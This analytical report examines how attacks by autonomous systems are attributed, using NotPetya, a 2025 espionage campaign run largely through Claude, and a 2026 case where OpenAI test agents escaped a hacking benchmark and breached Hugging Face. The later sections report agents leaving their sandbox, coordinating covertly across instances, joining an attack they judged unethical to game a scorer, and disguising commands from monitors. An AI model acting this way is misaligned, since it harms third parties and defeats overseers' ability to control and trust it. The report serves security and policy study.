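# Attribution of attacks by autonomous systems, and proposals for zones free of automated force

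## What attribution establishes and why thresholds depend on it

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. Governments use it to decide whether a rival has crossed a threshold and how to respond, from a diplomatic protest to war. It is easy to tell who sent an armoured division across a border. Hacking and drone attacks are harder to attribute, and attacks by systems that act without a person approving each step may be harder still, because even an investigator who has the machine may not know who sent it or whether anyone intended what it did.

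Governments and researchers have suggested improving attribution. They have also suggested agreements not to use automated force in certain places, against certain targets or for certain decisions, so that less depends on inferring an attacker's intent. Such an arrangement can be called a "no-automation zone", but this is not an established legal term, and the proposals differ over what they would ban.

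### What an investigator has to find out

An attack by an uncrewed machine or a program raises four questions:

- Whose machine was it?
- Who sent it?
- Did a person choose the target, or did the machine?
- Did anyone intend the result?

Answering one of these questions often settles nothing about the next, though they are easy to confuse. People sell, steal and capture drones, so a serial number may identify a factory and a buyer but not whoever launched the aircraft. Computers have the same problem. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study in which international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, tracing an operation to a government's computers is usually not enough to hold that government responsible, because somebody else may have broken into them.

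Even when everyone knows who fired, people can still disagree about whether the attack was intended and how far a machine was at fault. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States called it an accident, while Iranian leaders treated it as deliberate aggression, according to a paper on automation and escalation in The Forge, the Australian military's professional-education site. According to the same paper, the ship's automated Aegis combat system was to blame for misidentifying the airliner as a fighter. The US Navy's own inquiry concluded that the system had worked and that the crew had misread its data.

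In this report, an autonomous system is a weapon or program that selects and carries out actions against a target without a person approving each one. A remotely operated system is a machine that a person steers and commands through a live link. "Uncrewed system" covers both, and means only that nobody is aboard. The paper in The Forge instead classes remotely controlled drones as "automated" and reserves "autonomous" for machines with artificial intelligence that can learn and adapt. Under the definition used here, a program does not need intelligence to be autonomous, so a worm that copies itself from one computer to the next qualifies. An aircraft can be both remotely operated and autonomous in a single flight if a pilot steers it by radio most of the way and software picks the target in the last seconds.

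### NotPetya and the three kinds of attribution

Technical attribution links an attack to a machine, an operator or an organisation through physical or digital evidence. Legal attribution treats the attack as an act of a state under international law. In public attribution, a government or company openly names who was behind the attack. A government can have good technical evidence without making it public, or publicly accuse a rival without showing any evidence.

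NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide from 27 June 2017, is unusually well documented. According to the security firm Tripwire, the attackers hid it in an update to MeDoc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Most of Ukraine's financial and government institutions used the software. NotPetya encrypted files and demanded payment like ordinary ransomware, but its makers had provided no way to recover the data. *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack*, published by Help Net Security, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre classed the attack as destructive for that reason. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018), the malware reached roughly 200,000 computers through a flaw in Microsoft software that a leak of American intelligence tools had exposed. The shipping company Maersk alone spent about $300 million on recovery. Malik and colleagues cite an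 estimate of $10 billion in damage across 65 countries.

The technical case rests on resemblance to earlier attacks. Malik and colleagues take three markers from a later American indictment: the credential-stealing tool Mimikatz, disk-wiping code carried over from previous operations by the hacking group known as Sandworm, and an overlap in infrastructure with a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. Anyone can download Mimikatz for free, so on its own it proves very little, but the code and the infrastructure are better evidence. Malik and colleagues accept that no single marker would be enough and require several independent ones that point to the same state. Analysts call a group's habitual methods and tools its tradecraft profile.

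The indictment went beyond blaming a group and named individuals. In *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against members of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused four of the six of developing components of NotPetya. The department noted that charges are only accusations. Someone who developed a component also did not necessarily decide to release the finished weapon. Malik and colleagues find no public documentation of the chain of command that authorised NotPetya to spread by itself beyond Ukraine.

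Governments publicly attributed the attack on 15 February 2018, well before the indictment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. The British government then cited that assessment and "the broader context" in judging that the Kremlin was responsible, as The Washington Times (2018) reported. The step from the military to the Kremlin was thus partly political. Russia denied the accusations. The White House blamed the Russian military in a four-sentence statement that gave no evidence. Unlike the other governments, it promised "international consequences". A day later the Australian Government (2018) cited advice from its own intelligence agencies and consultation with Washington and London. The agreement among governments gives the attribution some support, but they had talked to each other, and outsiders could not tell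 how much of the evidence was independent.

That is a weakness if the aim is to persuade anyone who does not already trust the accuser. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a way to score state cyber operations for human control and takes attribution as given. But it adds that a working regime would need a standard of evidence, which it does not draft, including a rule against claims that rest on classified material the responding state cannot test. Under such a rule, the statements of February 2018 would have carried little weight by themselves. The indictment would have carried more, since it at least described particular acts by particular people.

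The attackers' intentions are still partly a matter of inference. About 80% of the damage fell in Ukraine, according to figures from the security company ESET cited in Axios's *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The British government said in *Russian military 'almost certainly' responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack* (WiredGov, 2018) that the malware's "indiscriminate design" had carried it further, to businesses elsewhere in Europe and in Russia itself. An attacker who wanted to hurt the whole world would probably have spared Russian firms. More likely, people chose Ukraine and the way in, the program found its other victims unaided, and its makers either misjudged how far it would spread or did not much care. The White House called the attack "reckless". NotPetya contained no AI, but nobody picked out most of the computers it destroyed,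 and that same feature makes autonomous attacks hard to judge.

### What the law asks

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In Nicaragua v. United States in 1986, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. The United States disputes this threshold and has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. A state that has suffered an unlawful act below the threshold may still respond with countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would otherwise be illegal. The White House did not call NotPetya an armed attack, and its statement cited no rule of international law.

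Countermeasures are lawful only against the state responsible, and self-defence also requires knowing whom to act against, so both depend on legal attribution. The rules for attribution are in articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under Article 4, whatever a state's own organs do, including its armed forces, counts as the act of the state. Article 8 covers people outside the government, whose conduct counts only if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The Nicaragua judgment made control hard to show. As Malik and colleagues summarise it, the court required effective control of the particular operation, and held that even financing, organising and equipping a force, selecting its targets and planning its operations was not enough.

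The wording of a public accusation can therefore matter a good deal. Britain and the United States named the Russian military, which is an organ of the state. Australia blamed "Russian state sponsored actors". On a strict reading of that phrase, a lawyer would still have to prove that the state controlled those actors.

Malik and colleagues argue that many writers on autonomous weapons start from Article 8 when they should start from Article 4. If a military cyber command fields an autonomous system, the state is responsible for what the system does, whether a person or a program carried out the final act. This seems right, and it means that autonomy leaves a smaller gap in the law than people often suppose. (Acts that nobody ordered are a harder matter, which arose with the intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.) But the argument applies only after someone has shown that the command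 fielded the system, so the difficulty lies in proving that.

### Why some limits hold

A threshold here is a limit that both sides recognise, and each expects a stronger response if it is crossed. The line between a use of force and an armed attack is a legal threshold, but many of the thresholds that restrain states in practice are unwritten. The best-known account of these unwritten thresholds comes from the economist Thomas Schelling.

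Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a limit in war gets its authority from what each side expects of the other, and that physical or legal differences help mainly by giving those expectations something to settle on. Nuclear weapons had become so small and accurate that some strategists saw them as just another form of artillery, with no reason to treat them differently in a limited war. Schelling thought this confused a weapon's effects with the way limits come about. The terrain a hundred miles north of the Soviet-Iranian border differs little from the terrain a hundred miles south of it, yet troops who crossed that border would have changed the nature of a war. The border matters because it is the one obvious place to stop. If the Soviet Union had let an enemy cross it without a dramatic reply, it would have admitted that its territory was open to a gradually expanding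 war.

This severely restricts which limits can work. Enemies in a war mostly cannot negotiate the details, so they have to arrive at the same rule by watching each other's moves. Schelling suggested a test in which a group of people, without consulting one another, each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. The limit can specify any size of weapon, kind of target or rate of use. He predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would match others, while those who chose more finely graded limits would match few or none. He claimed only that simplicity and distinctness matter in practice when two parties must coordinate without communicating, not that the test would prove which limits last in war.

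Schelling returned to the point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a chapter that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War, though Japan used it in China. Schelling observed that "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, while "no gas" raised none of them. Similarly, a side that allows itself ten nuclear weapons has no good reason to refuse itself an eleventh, and once it has struck one uniquely important target it will find a second that is nearly as compelling. So "none at all" is easier to keep than "only a little". Any use plainly violates a total ban, but under a partial ban both sides can argue about every case, and each can honestly believe that the other cheated first.

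Schelling also thought such limits were fragile. He expected the ban on nuclear use to lose most of its force after a single breach, and he thought governments could gradually weaken it without breaching it, for instance by using nuclear explosives in earth-moving projects until the explosives seemed ordinary.

The political scientist Richard Smoke built a definition of escalation on the same idea in *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977). In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he defined escalation as "an action that crosses a saliency which defines the current limits of a war". A saliency is a conspicuous limit of the kind Schelling described. Under this definition, whether an attack is escalation depends on whether it crosses an existing limit, not on its size. Smoke added that an attacker cannot know the full consequences of the action, including how the opponent's reaction may lead to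 further limits being crossed.

Schelling argued that a state replies to a breach largely because of what it would seem to have accepted if it did not. This reasoning depends on knowing who the attacker is, which Schelling mostly takes for granted in his examples, since everybody knows whose army has crossed a frontier. A victim that cannot tell who was responsible may stay silent because it does not know whom to answer, and the attacker may take the silence for consent. Or the victim may punish the wrong party, which then has a breach of its own to answer. In either case the two sides no longer share an understanding of where the limit is, and on Schelling's theory the limit consists only of that understanding.

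### How autonomy could weaken a threshold

The claim that the cases in this report test is that autonomous systems make this failure more likely. It has three steps.

Autonomous systems can leave less evidence of who sent them. A remotely operated drone needs a live link, so investigators can look for a signal, a control station and a crew with orders. Human hackers have habits, which analysts used to tie NotPetya to Sandworm. A machine that flies or hacks on its own may have no link to trace and none of its owner's habits. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where satellites that detect launches and the forensic study of nuclear material mean that no attacker could expect to get away with an attack. The paper argues that AI might change that by making possible weapons whose origin is very difficult to trace, such as sophisticated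 cyberattacks. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less reason to respect a limit.

Autonomy also makes it harder to tell accident from intent. A government whose drone has strayed over a border can plead a malfunction, and the plea may be true. Schelling describes a breach as an overt and dramatic act, and an act that might be a software fault is neither. The paper in The Forge lists this ambiguity as one of three features of an escalatory technology, along with obscuring the limits themselves and leaving less time for decisions. It focuses on victims who mistake an error for an attack, as in its account of Flight 655. It is just as possible for a victim to excuse a deliberate act as a malfunction, which teaches the attacker that the excuse works. Some acts also fall between accident and intent. *Explaining Limited Conflicts* describes crisis models in which no player ever decides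 on war, but a player may give up some control and so raise the risk of one. A government that sends an autonomous weapon into a contested area without knowing quite what it will do has arguably given up control in this way.

Finally, there may be less time to identify the attacker. Britain and the United States took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, and the indictment came more than three years after the attack. They could wait because the damage was done and they didn't have to respond immediately. An attack that continued and adapted at machine speed would not allow such a delay. Schelling distinguished between responding to an escalation to avert defeat and responding to punish a breach of the rules. A state can often defend itself against a machine without knowing who sent it, but it cannot sensibly punish anyone until it knows. If it has to decide before investigators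 have finished, it will be guessing who was responsible.

None of the steps is certain, and some evidence counts against them. If the indictment is right, people carried out NotPetya, yet attribution was still slow and contested, so autonomy does not explain every delay. An AI program that runs on a company's servers may leave fuller records than a human hacker would. Doubt can also restrain a government by giving it a respectable reason to wait. In wargames, officers have responded more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. The claim would gain support from cases in which investigators identified the machine but could not determine who sent it or what anyone intended because the machine had acted independently.

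## The 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic traced to a Chinese state group

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers tried to break into roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a handful of cases.

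Anthropic ran the attackers' main tool and had records of them using it, whereas the investigators of NotPetya had to work backwards from the code it left on its victims' computers. If AI agents are ever easier to trace than human hackers, they should be in a case like this.

### How much of the work Claude did

The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of steps with software tools. The attackers built a framework that assigned tasks to many copies of Claude at once and connected them to network scanners, password crackers and other hacking tools, most of them freely available. Claude mapped each target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected passwords, searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence.

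People made the larger decisions, choosing which organisations to attack and approving the step from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final selection of data to take. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

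Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pattern and pace of requests, which at the peak often came several times a second. The announcement first gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. The estimate measures effort rather than control, since an operator who picks every victim and approves every theft is directing the campaign even if those decisions take only a few minutes.

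Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. Klein estimated that the attacks would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but said they still needed a human operator, which is why the company had not called them fully automatic. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

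Claude was acting autonomously by the definition used here, since nobody approved each scan or login. But people had more control over who was harmed than they did with NotPetya.

### What Anthropic could see

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress on 17 December 2025 that one of the company's automated systems had flagged suspicious activity and that staff then investigated (House Homeland Security Committee, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). This happened within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

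A model provider, the company that runs an AI model for customers, can see users' accounts and instructions, the time of each request, the tools the model calls and what those tools return. Anthropic noticed, for instance, that the amount of data going into Claude was far out of proportion to the amount of text coming out. It concluded that Claude was analysing stolen files, not writing explanations for a person to read. Victims would struggle to collect such evidence because they see only what arrives on their own networks.

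Anthropic's records do not show who was using Claude, who employed that person or who gave the order. They also leave out anything the attackers did without Claude. Anthropic found signs that the operators had passed their access to other teams, so some of those teams' work may be missing. Damage to the victims is also hard to judge, because Claude may have been wrong when it reported a successful break-in. Anthropic said it had validated the handful of successes, but it named no victims and did not explain how it had checked.

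So the records helped answer some of the four questions about an attack much more than others. They identified the machine at once, but this did not help find the attacker, because the model was Anthropic's own and ran on American infrastructure. They showed that people had chosen the target organisations, although Claude often decided which systems to try once it was inside. The instructions and approvals also leave little doubt that the operators meant to break in and steal data. The records could not directly show who had sent the operators.

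### The evidence against China

Anthropic's report attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without publishing any evidence for the link. The announcement said the company held this view "with high confidence". The reasons came out later, piecemeal.

Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that the choice of targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said the company had further evidence it could not disclose. At the December hearing, Graham gave a similar list under oath, including technical evidence from the network the attackers had used to hide where they were connecting from. He added that they kept to the Chinese working day, including its lunch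 breaks.

The working hours are the most vivid evidence but probably the weakest. They suggest a time zone and a calendar, but a private contractor in China keeps the same hours as an intelligence officer, and so could anyone imitating a Chinese group. The hours, lunches and holidays also all come from one set of logs, so they count as one piece of evidence, not three. The choice of targets does little to identify the attacker, because many kinds of spies would want to steal from technology companies and government agencies. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, as it was for NotPetya, but Anthropic has not published the details outsiders would need to judge it.

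The evidence as a whole makes a Chinese operation plausible, perhaps likely, but gives less support to the claim that the state was behind it. The report called the group "state-sponsored", and Graham said it was sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. Neither description places the operators inside a state organ. A group can serve the Ministry's goals without taking its orders, so a lawyer would still have to prove state control, as with Australia's wording on NotPetya.

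China denied the accusation the day after the announcement. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). A government would probably say this whether or not it was guilty, but Lin had a point about the evidence, since Anthropic's report did not explain how it identified the hackers.

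### What outside researchers doubted

Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and server addresses that other organisations can search for. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had given none, so defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Murray contrasted this with a recent advisory on Chinese state-sponsored espionage in which American and allied agencies did publish such details. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that there was "nothing in the report" that defenders could act on.

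Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, and did not want to make them public. This answer is reasonable on defence, at least for the recipients, but poor on attribution, because everyone else still has to take the company's word. If Anthropic had published the indicators, other researchers could have compared them with what they knew of Chinese groups, although publication would not have proved that a state was responsible.

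IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling people that they were "being played by people who want regulatory capture". He accused companies of using dubious studies to frighten governments into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic and Meta both had interests at stake. Anthropic's interests are a reason to want its evidence, but they do not show who carried out the attack.

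Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised another doubt in CyberScoop's article. Saade found it odd that Chinese state hackers, who have private models of their own, would pick an American one whose owner was likely to catch them, and suspected that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham's testimony contains a simpler explanation, that they used Claude because it was better than anything they had at home. Graham credited American limits on chip exports for that, and was urging Congress to keep them. Both explanations fit the published facts. If Saade is right, the logs show what the operators meant to do but not what their superiors wanted from it.

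The argument about autonomy was narrower than the headlines implied. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told The Star that the campaign was not fully automated and still relied on people for key parts, which is close to what Klein said. Jen Easterly, a former director of America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the output was. Anthropic's count of four to six decisions covers approvals, not how often the operators had to correct Claude or start again.

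### When a company names a state

Companies had accused China before. Royal Hansen of Google told the same hearing that Chinese hackers had compromised Google in 2009 and that the company had spoken openly about it. Google was the victim in that case, whereas Anthropic owned the tool that the attackers used. That gave Anthropic better records, but also an interest in who was blamed, because misuse by a sophisticated state is less embarrassing than misuse by an ordinary criminal. This is no reason to think that Anthropic invented the link, but it makes outside checks more valuable.

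A company can ban accounts and warn victims, but it cannot impose sanctions or take countermeasures, and its accusation does not commit any government to act. This may suit a government that would rather not respond. On Schelling's account, a state that ignores a breach seems to accept it. If only a company has made the accusation, the government can stay quiet without conceding that there was a breach, but the accused state learns little about what the government will tolerate. The stakes were fairly low in this case because stealing data falls far short of an armed attack. Leaving the accusation to a company would be more troubling after an attack on a power grid.

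Members of Congress soon dropped the caution in Anthropic's wording. On 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked the company to testify, in a letter that relied on Anthropic's own report for the attribution. The committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the campaign a "PRC cyber operation" in its headline. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said that the Chinese government had "launched the first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country", and used this to argue against selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. The subcommittee chairman, Andy Ogles, called the campaign "an intentional attack to undermine the United States of America". Anthropic had described espionage by a state-sponsored group against targets in several countries, and nobody at the hearing produced independent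 evidence for these stronger claims.

No government appears to have publicly confirmed the finding. Independent agencies had not confirmed it when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Four months later, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, the American intelligence chief, Gabbard (2026), illustrated the threat from AI hacking with a different case, an extortion campaign in August 2025, which she did not link to any state. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking methods, lists GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording.

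Officials may have confirmed the link in private, or doubted it, or had diplomatic reasons to say nothing. They have publicly accused Chinese organisations in other cases. Britain and its allies linked three China-based companies to a global hacking campaign and published technical details, in NCSC's *UK and allies expose China-based technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign*. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA accused four Chinese AI developers of copying the abilities of American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026).

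### What Anthropic disclosed later

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published that same September, gave much more detail about other groups. It linked one set of attacks on Ukrainian and European targets to Russian state espionage, and supported this with an operator's online alias, malware names and indicators of compromise. The attribution also matched public reporting on a known Russian group, Midnight Blizzard, so outsiders had something to compare it with. But the report described the 2025 campaign only as a "suspected state-sponsored" operation and added no evidence about who had run it. That wording is weaker than "high confidence", though it may just be less careful.

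Some of the new findings make the 2025 attribution look less secure. Anthropic had emphasised at the time how well resourced and professional the attackers were. By 2026 it had concluded that sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind an operation, because AI let individuals run campaigns that had recently needed a skilled team. Two undergraduates in Hunan province belonged to a group that targeted about fifty organisations, including foreign governments. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic called this espionage, and some of the material the group collected matched state intelligence priorities, but the company did not call the group state-sponsored.

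The first thing a provider sees is the account an attack came from, and this can mislead. If the attacker used a stolen access key, the activity at first appears to come from the key's owner. Anthropic found a hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on keys stolen from its customers, mixing the attacks with the owners' normal traffic.

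## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026, an attack that nobody ordered

The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign chose their victims, although Claude did most of the work. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though no person had chosen it as a target. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack and did not realise that they had attacked anyone. Within days Hugging Face could describe the intrusion in great detail, but it could not say who was behind it until OpenAI happened to ask for help with some stolen passwords.

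### From 8 to 21 July

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

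The agents left their test environment and reached the internet. The main events, with times in UTC, come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes at length:

- 8 July: Agents in the test reach the public internet.
- 9 July: At 02:28 an agent carries out the first action that Hugging Face later recovered.
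- 11 July: Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that serve its users. They extract internal data at 04:38 and run their first command there at 16:07.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cuts off their access. The last recovered action is at 14:14.
- 16 July: The public learns of the intrusion from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which names no attacker.
- 19 July: A security alert leads OpenAI to agents that are attacking its own internal systems.
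- 20 July: The two companies compare notes and find that OpenAI's agents were probably behind the intrusion.
- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) announces that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions by the agents, according to *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, its online replay of the attack. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put nearly 44 percent of them on 11 July. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, but in under thirteen hours the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control across several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to contain hacking-test challenges and solutions.

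The two companies' timelines differ in places. Hugging Face puts the agents' first command with full control of an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July, and Dubach uses the same time in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. According to OpenAI's report, the agents first ran code on what appears to be the same machine at 08:30 and first gained full control at 11:34. The timelines also start at different points, Hugging Face's at the first action it recovered and OpenAI's at the first internet access. Agents in a separate OpenAI training run had used other people's Hugging Face accounts as early as May, though OpenAI has no evidence of a connection with the July attack.

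A smaller discrepancy concerns the date of OpenAI's first call to Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gives 17 July, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, gives 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. These discrepancies don't change who did what, but two cooperative companies with good logs and no reason to mislead each other about the hour still produced timelines that disagree by several hours.

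### Why the victim could not name the sender

While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine they had used as a base. It matched these with records from its own systems to follow the attack command by command. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face used an AI model to decode it. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own computers. Using the model cut the analysis from days to hours.

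Even so, on 16 July Hugging Face did not know who had sent the agents or which model they ran on. It could not tell whether the attacker had defeated a commercial model's safeguards or used an open model that had none. The agents worked from a machine that belonged to another company's customer, used passwords that strangers had accidentally exposed, and passed instructions through public websites. They never set up a server of their own, and each of these trails led to a bystander. An investigator who traced the attack only as far as the account would have accused the wrong party, as with the hacktivist who used stolen keys.

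Hugging Face's investigation had turned up one better clue, the name of a server on OpenAI's internal network. Wijk and colleagues also found that Hugging Face had sometimes rejected agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. But a server name would not have settled who was responsible, because somebody might have broken into OpenAI too, and that would have seemed more likely than what actually happened.

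The two investigations came together almost by accident. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected agents attacking the company's internal systems, separately from the attack on Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to an outside account where agents had stored files, including some containing Hugging Face passwords. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its own intruder had stolen them. It had also found the same outside account and the OpenAI server name. Any one of these matches might have been a coincidence, but it was hard to explain all of them that way.

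OpenAI's statement of 21 July said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate for the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI linked that activity to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face answered its questions. A few days earlier, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. If Hugging Face had asked then whether OpenAI was the attacker, OpenAI would presumably have sincerely denied it.

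### What the agents wanted

From the actions it had recovered, Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. OpenAI said much the same on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, reached a somewhat different conclusion. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not yield the flag. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags without solving anything. But they wrongly believed that OpenAI was using an automated scorer that would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

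Even with thousands of logged commands, the victim identified only the agents' general purpose correctly and was mistaken about their particular reason. The error did no harm in this case, but it is unclear whether anyone could have corrected it from outside.

Some evidence also suggests that the agents showed restraint. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the technical timeline, told Fortune that the agents had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that simulates the action without performing it. Carreira thought the attacker "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do.

 

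OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Some took on the role of coordinator and assigned tasks to the others. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

No person chose Hugging Face as a target or wanted anyone to break into it, but people did create the risk. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and the company had warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the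 vulnerabilities they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI has since accepted that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

The evidence about intent also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues depended on data that OpenAI supplied, and they could not question the research model. Because there was far too much material to read, they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they warned that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. A provider's records are an advantage for attribution only if the agents cannot rewrite them, and about 7 percent of these transcripts contained commands that the agents had disguised as other commands. The investigators found only small tests aimed at fooling the scorer, but they could not rule out subtler tampering.

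### A hypothetical: the same intrusion in a power grid

Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thought that this would have caused an international crisis. In a harder hypothetical case, two rival states are already in a crisis when agents escape from a test run by one side's military and break into the company that runs the other side's power grid. Everything else happens as it did in July.

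By 12 July the grid company would know that an intruder had administrator access to several of its systems, had copied private code and had tried out destructive commands in simulation. Carreira saw the simulated commands as caution, but in a crisis they would look like a rehearsal for an attack. The intruder would seem to have a large staff working day and night in specialised teams, so the rival's armed forces would be the obvious suspect.

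Activity then falls sharply. In the real case, many of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest, and Wijk and colleagues think that an unexpected outside process killed them. A government looking for signals might take the lull as an offer to back down, or as a sign that preparations were complete. If it confronted its rival, the rival would ask its commanders and truthfully report that nobody had ordered an attack.

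The government would probably conclude that the rival was preparing to black out the country. Although it would have identified the sender correctly, it would be wrong about the intention, and better technical attribution would only make it more confident in that mistake.

Some considerations make the outlook less gloomy. The lights would still be on, so the government would have time to wait, and its spies might know something about the rival's plans. Agents looking for test answers also have much less reason to enter a power grid than a site full of AI datasets. But twelve days passed between the first recovered action and OpenAI's statement, nearly the length of the Cuban missile crisis. And the two companies worked out what had happened by telling each other which passwords they had found. A military would be reluctant to do that with an enemy, and the enemy might not believe logs that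 the agents had been able to alter.

### Whose act it would be

The real intrusion raised no question of state responsibility, since one private American company's software had attacked another's. Domestic law was more relevant, and Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the American computer-crime statute. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that escaped its creator's control. An appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction, although he had not meant to do damage, because he had meant to get into other people's computers without permission. In the OpenAI case, it is hard to identify anyone who intended even the unauthorized access.

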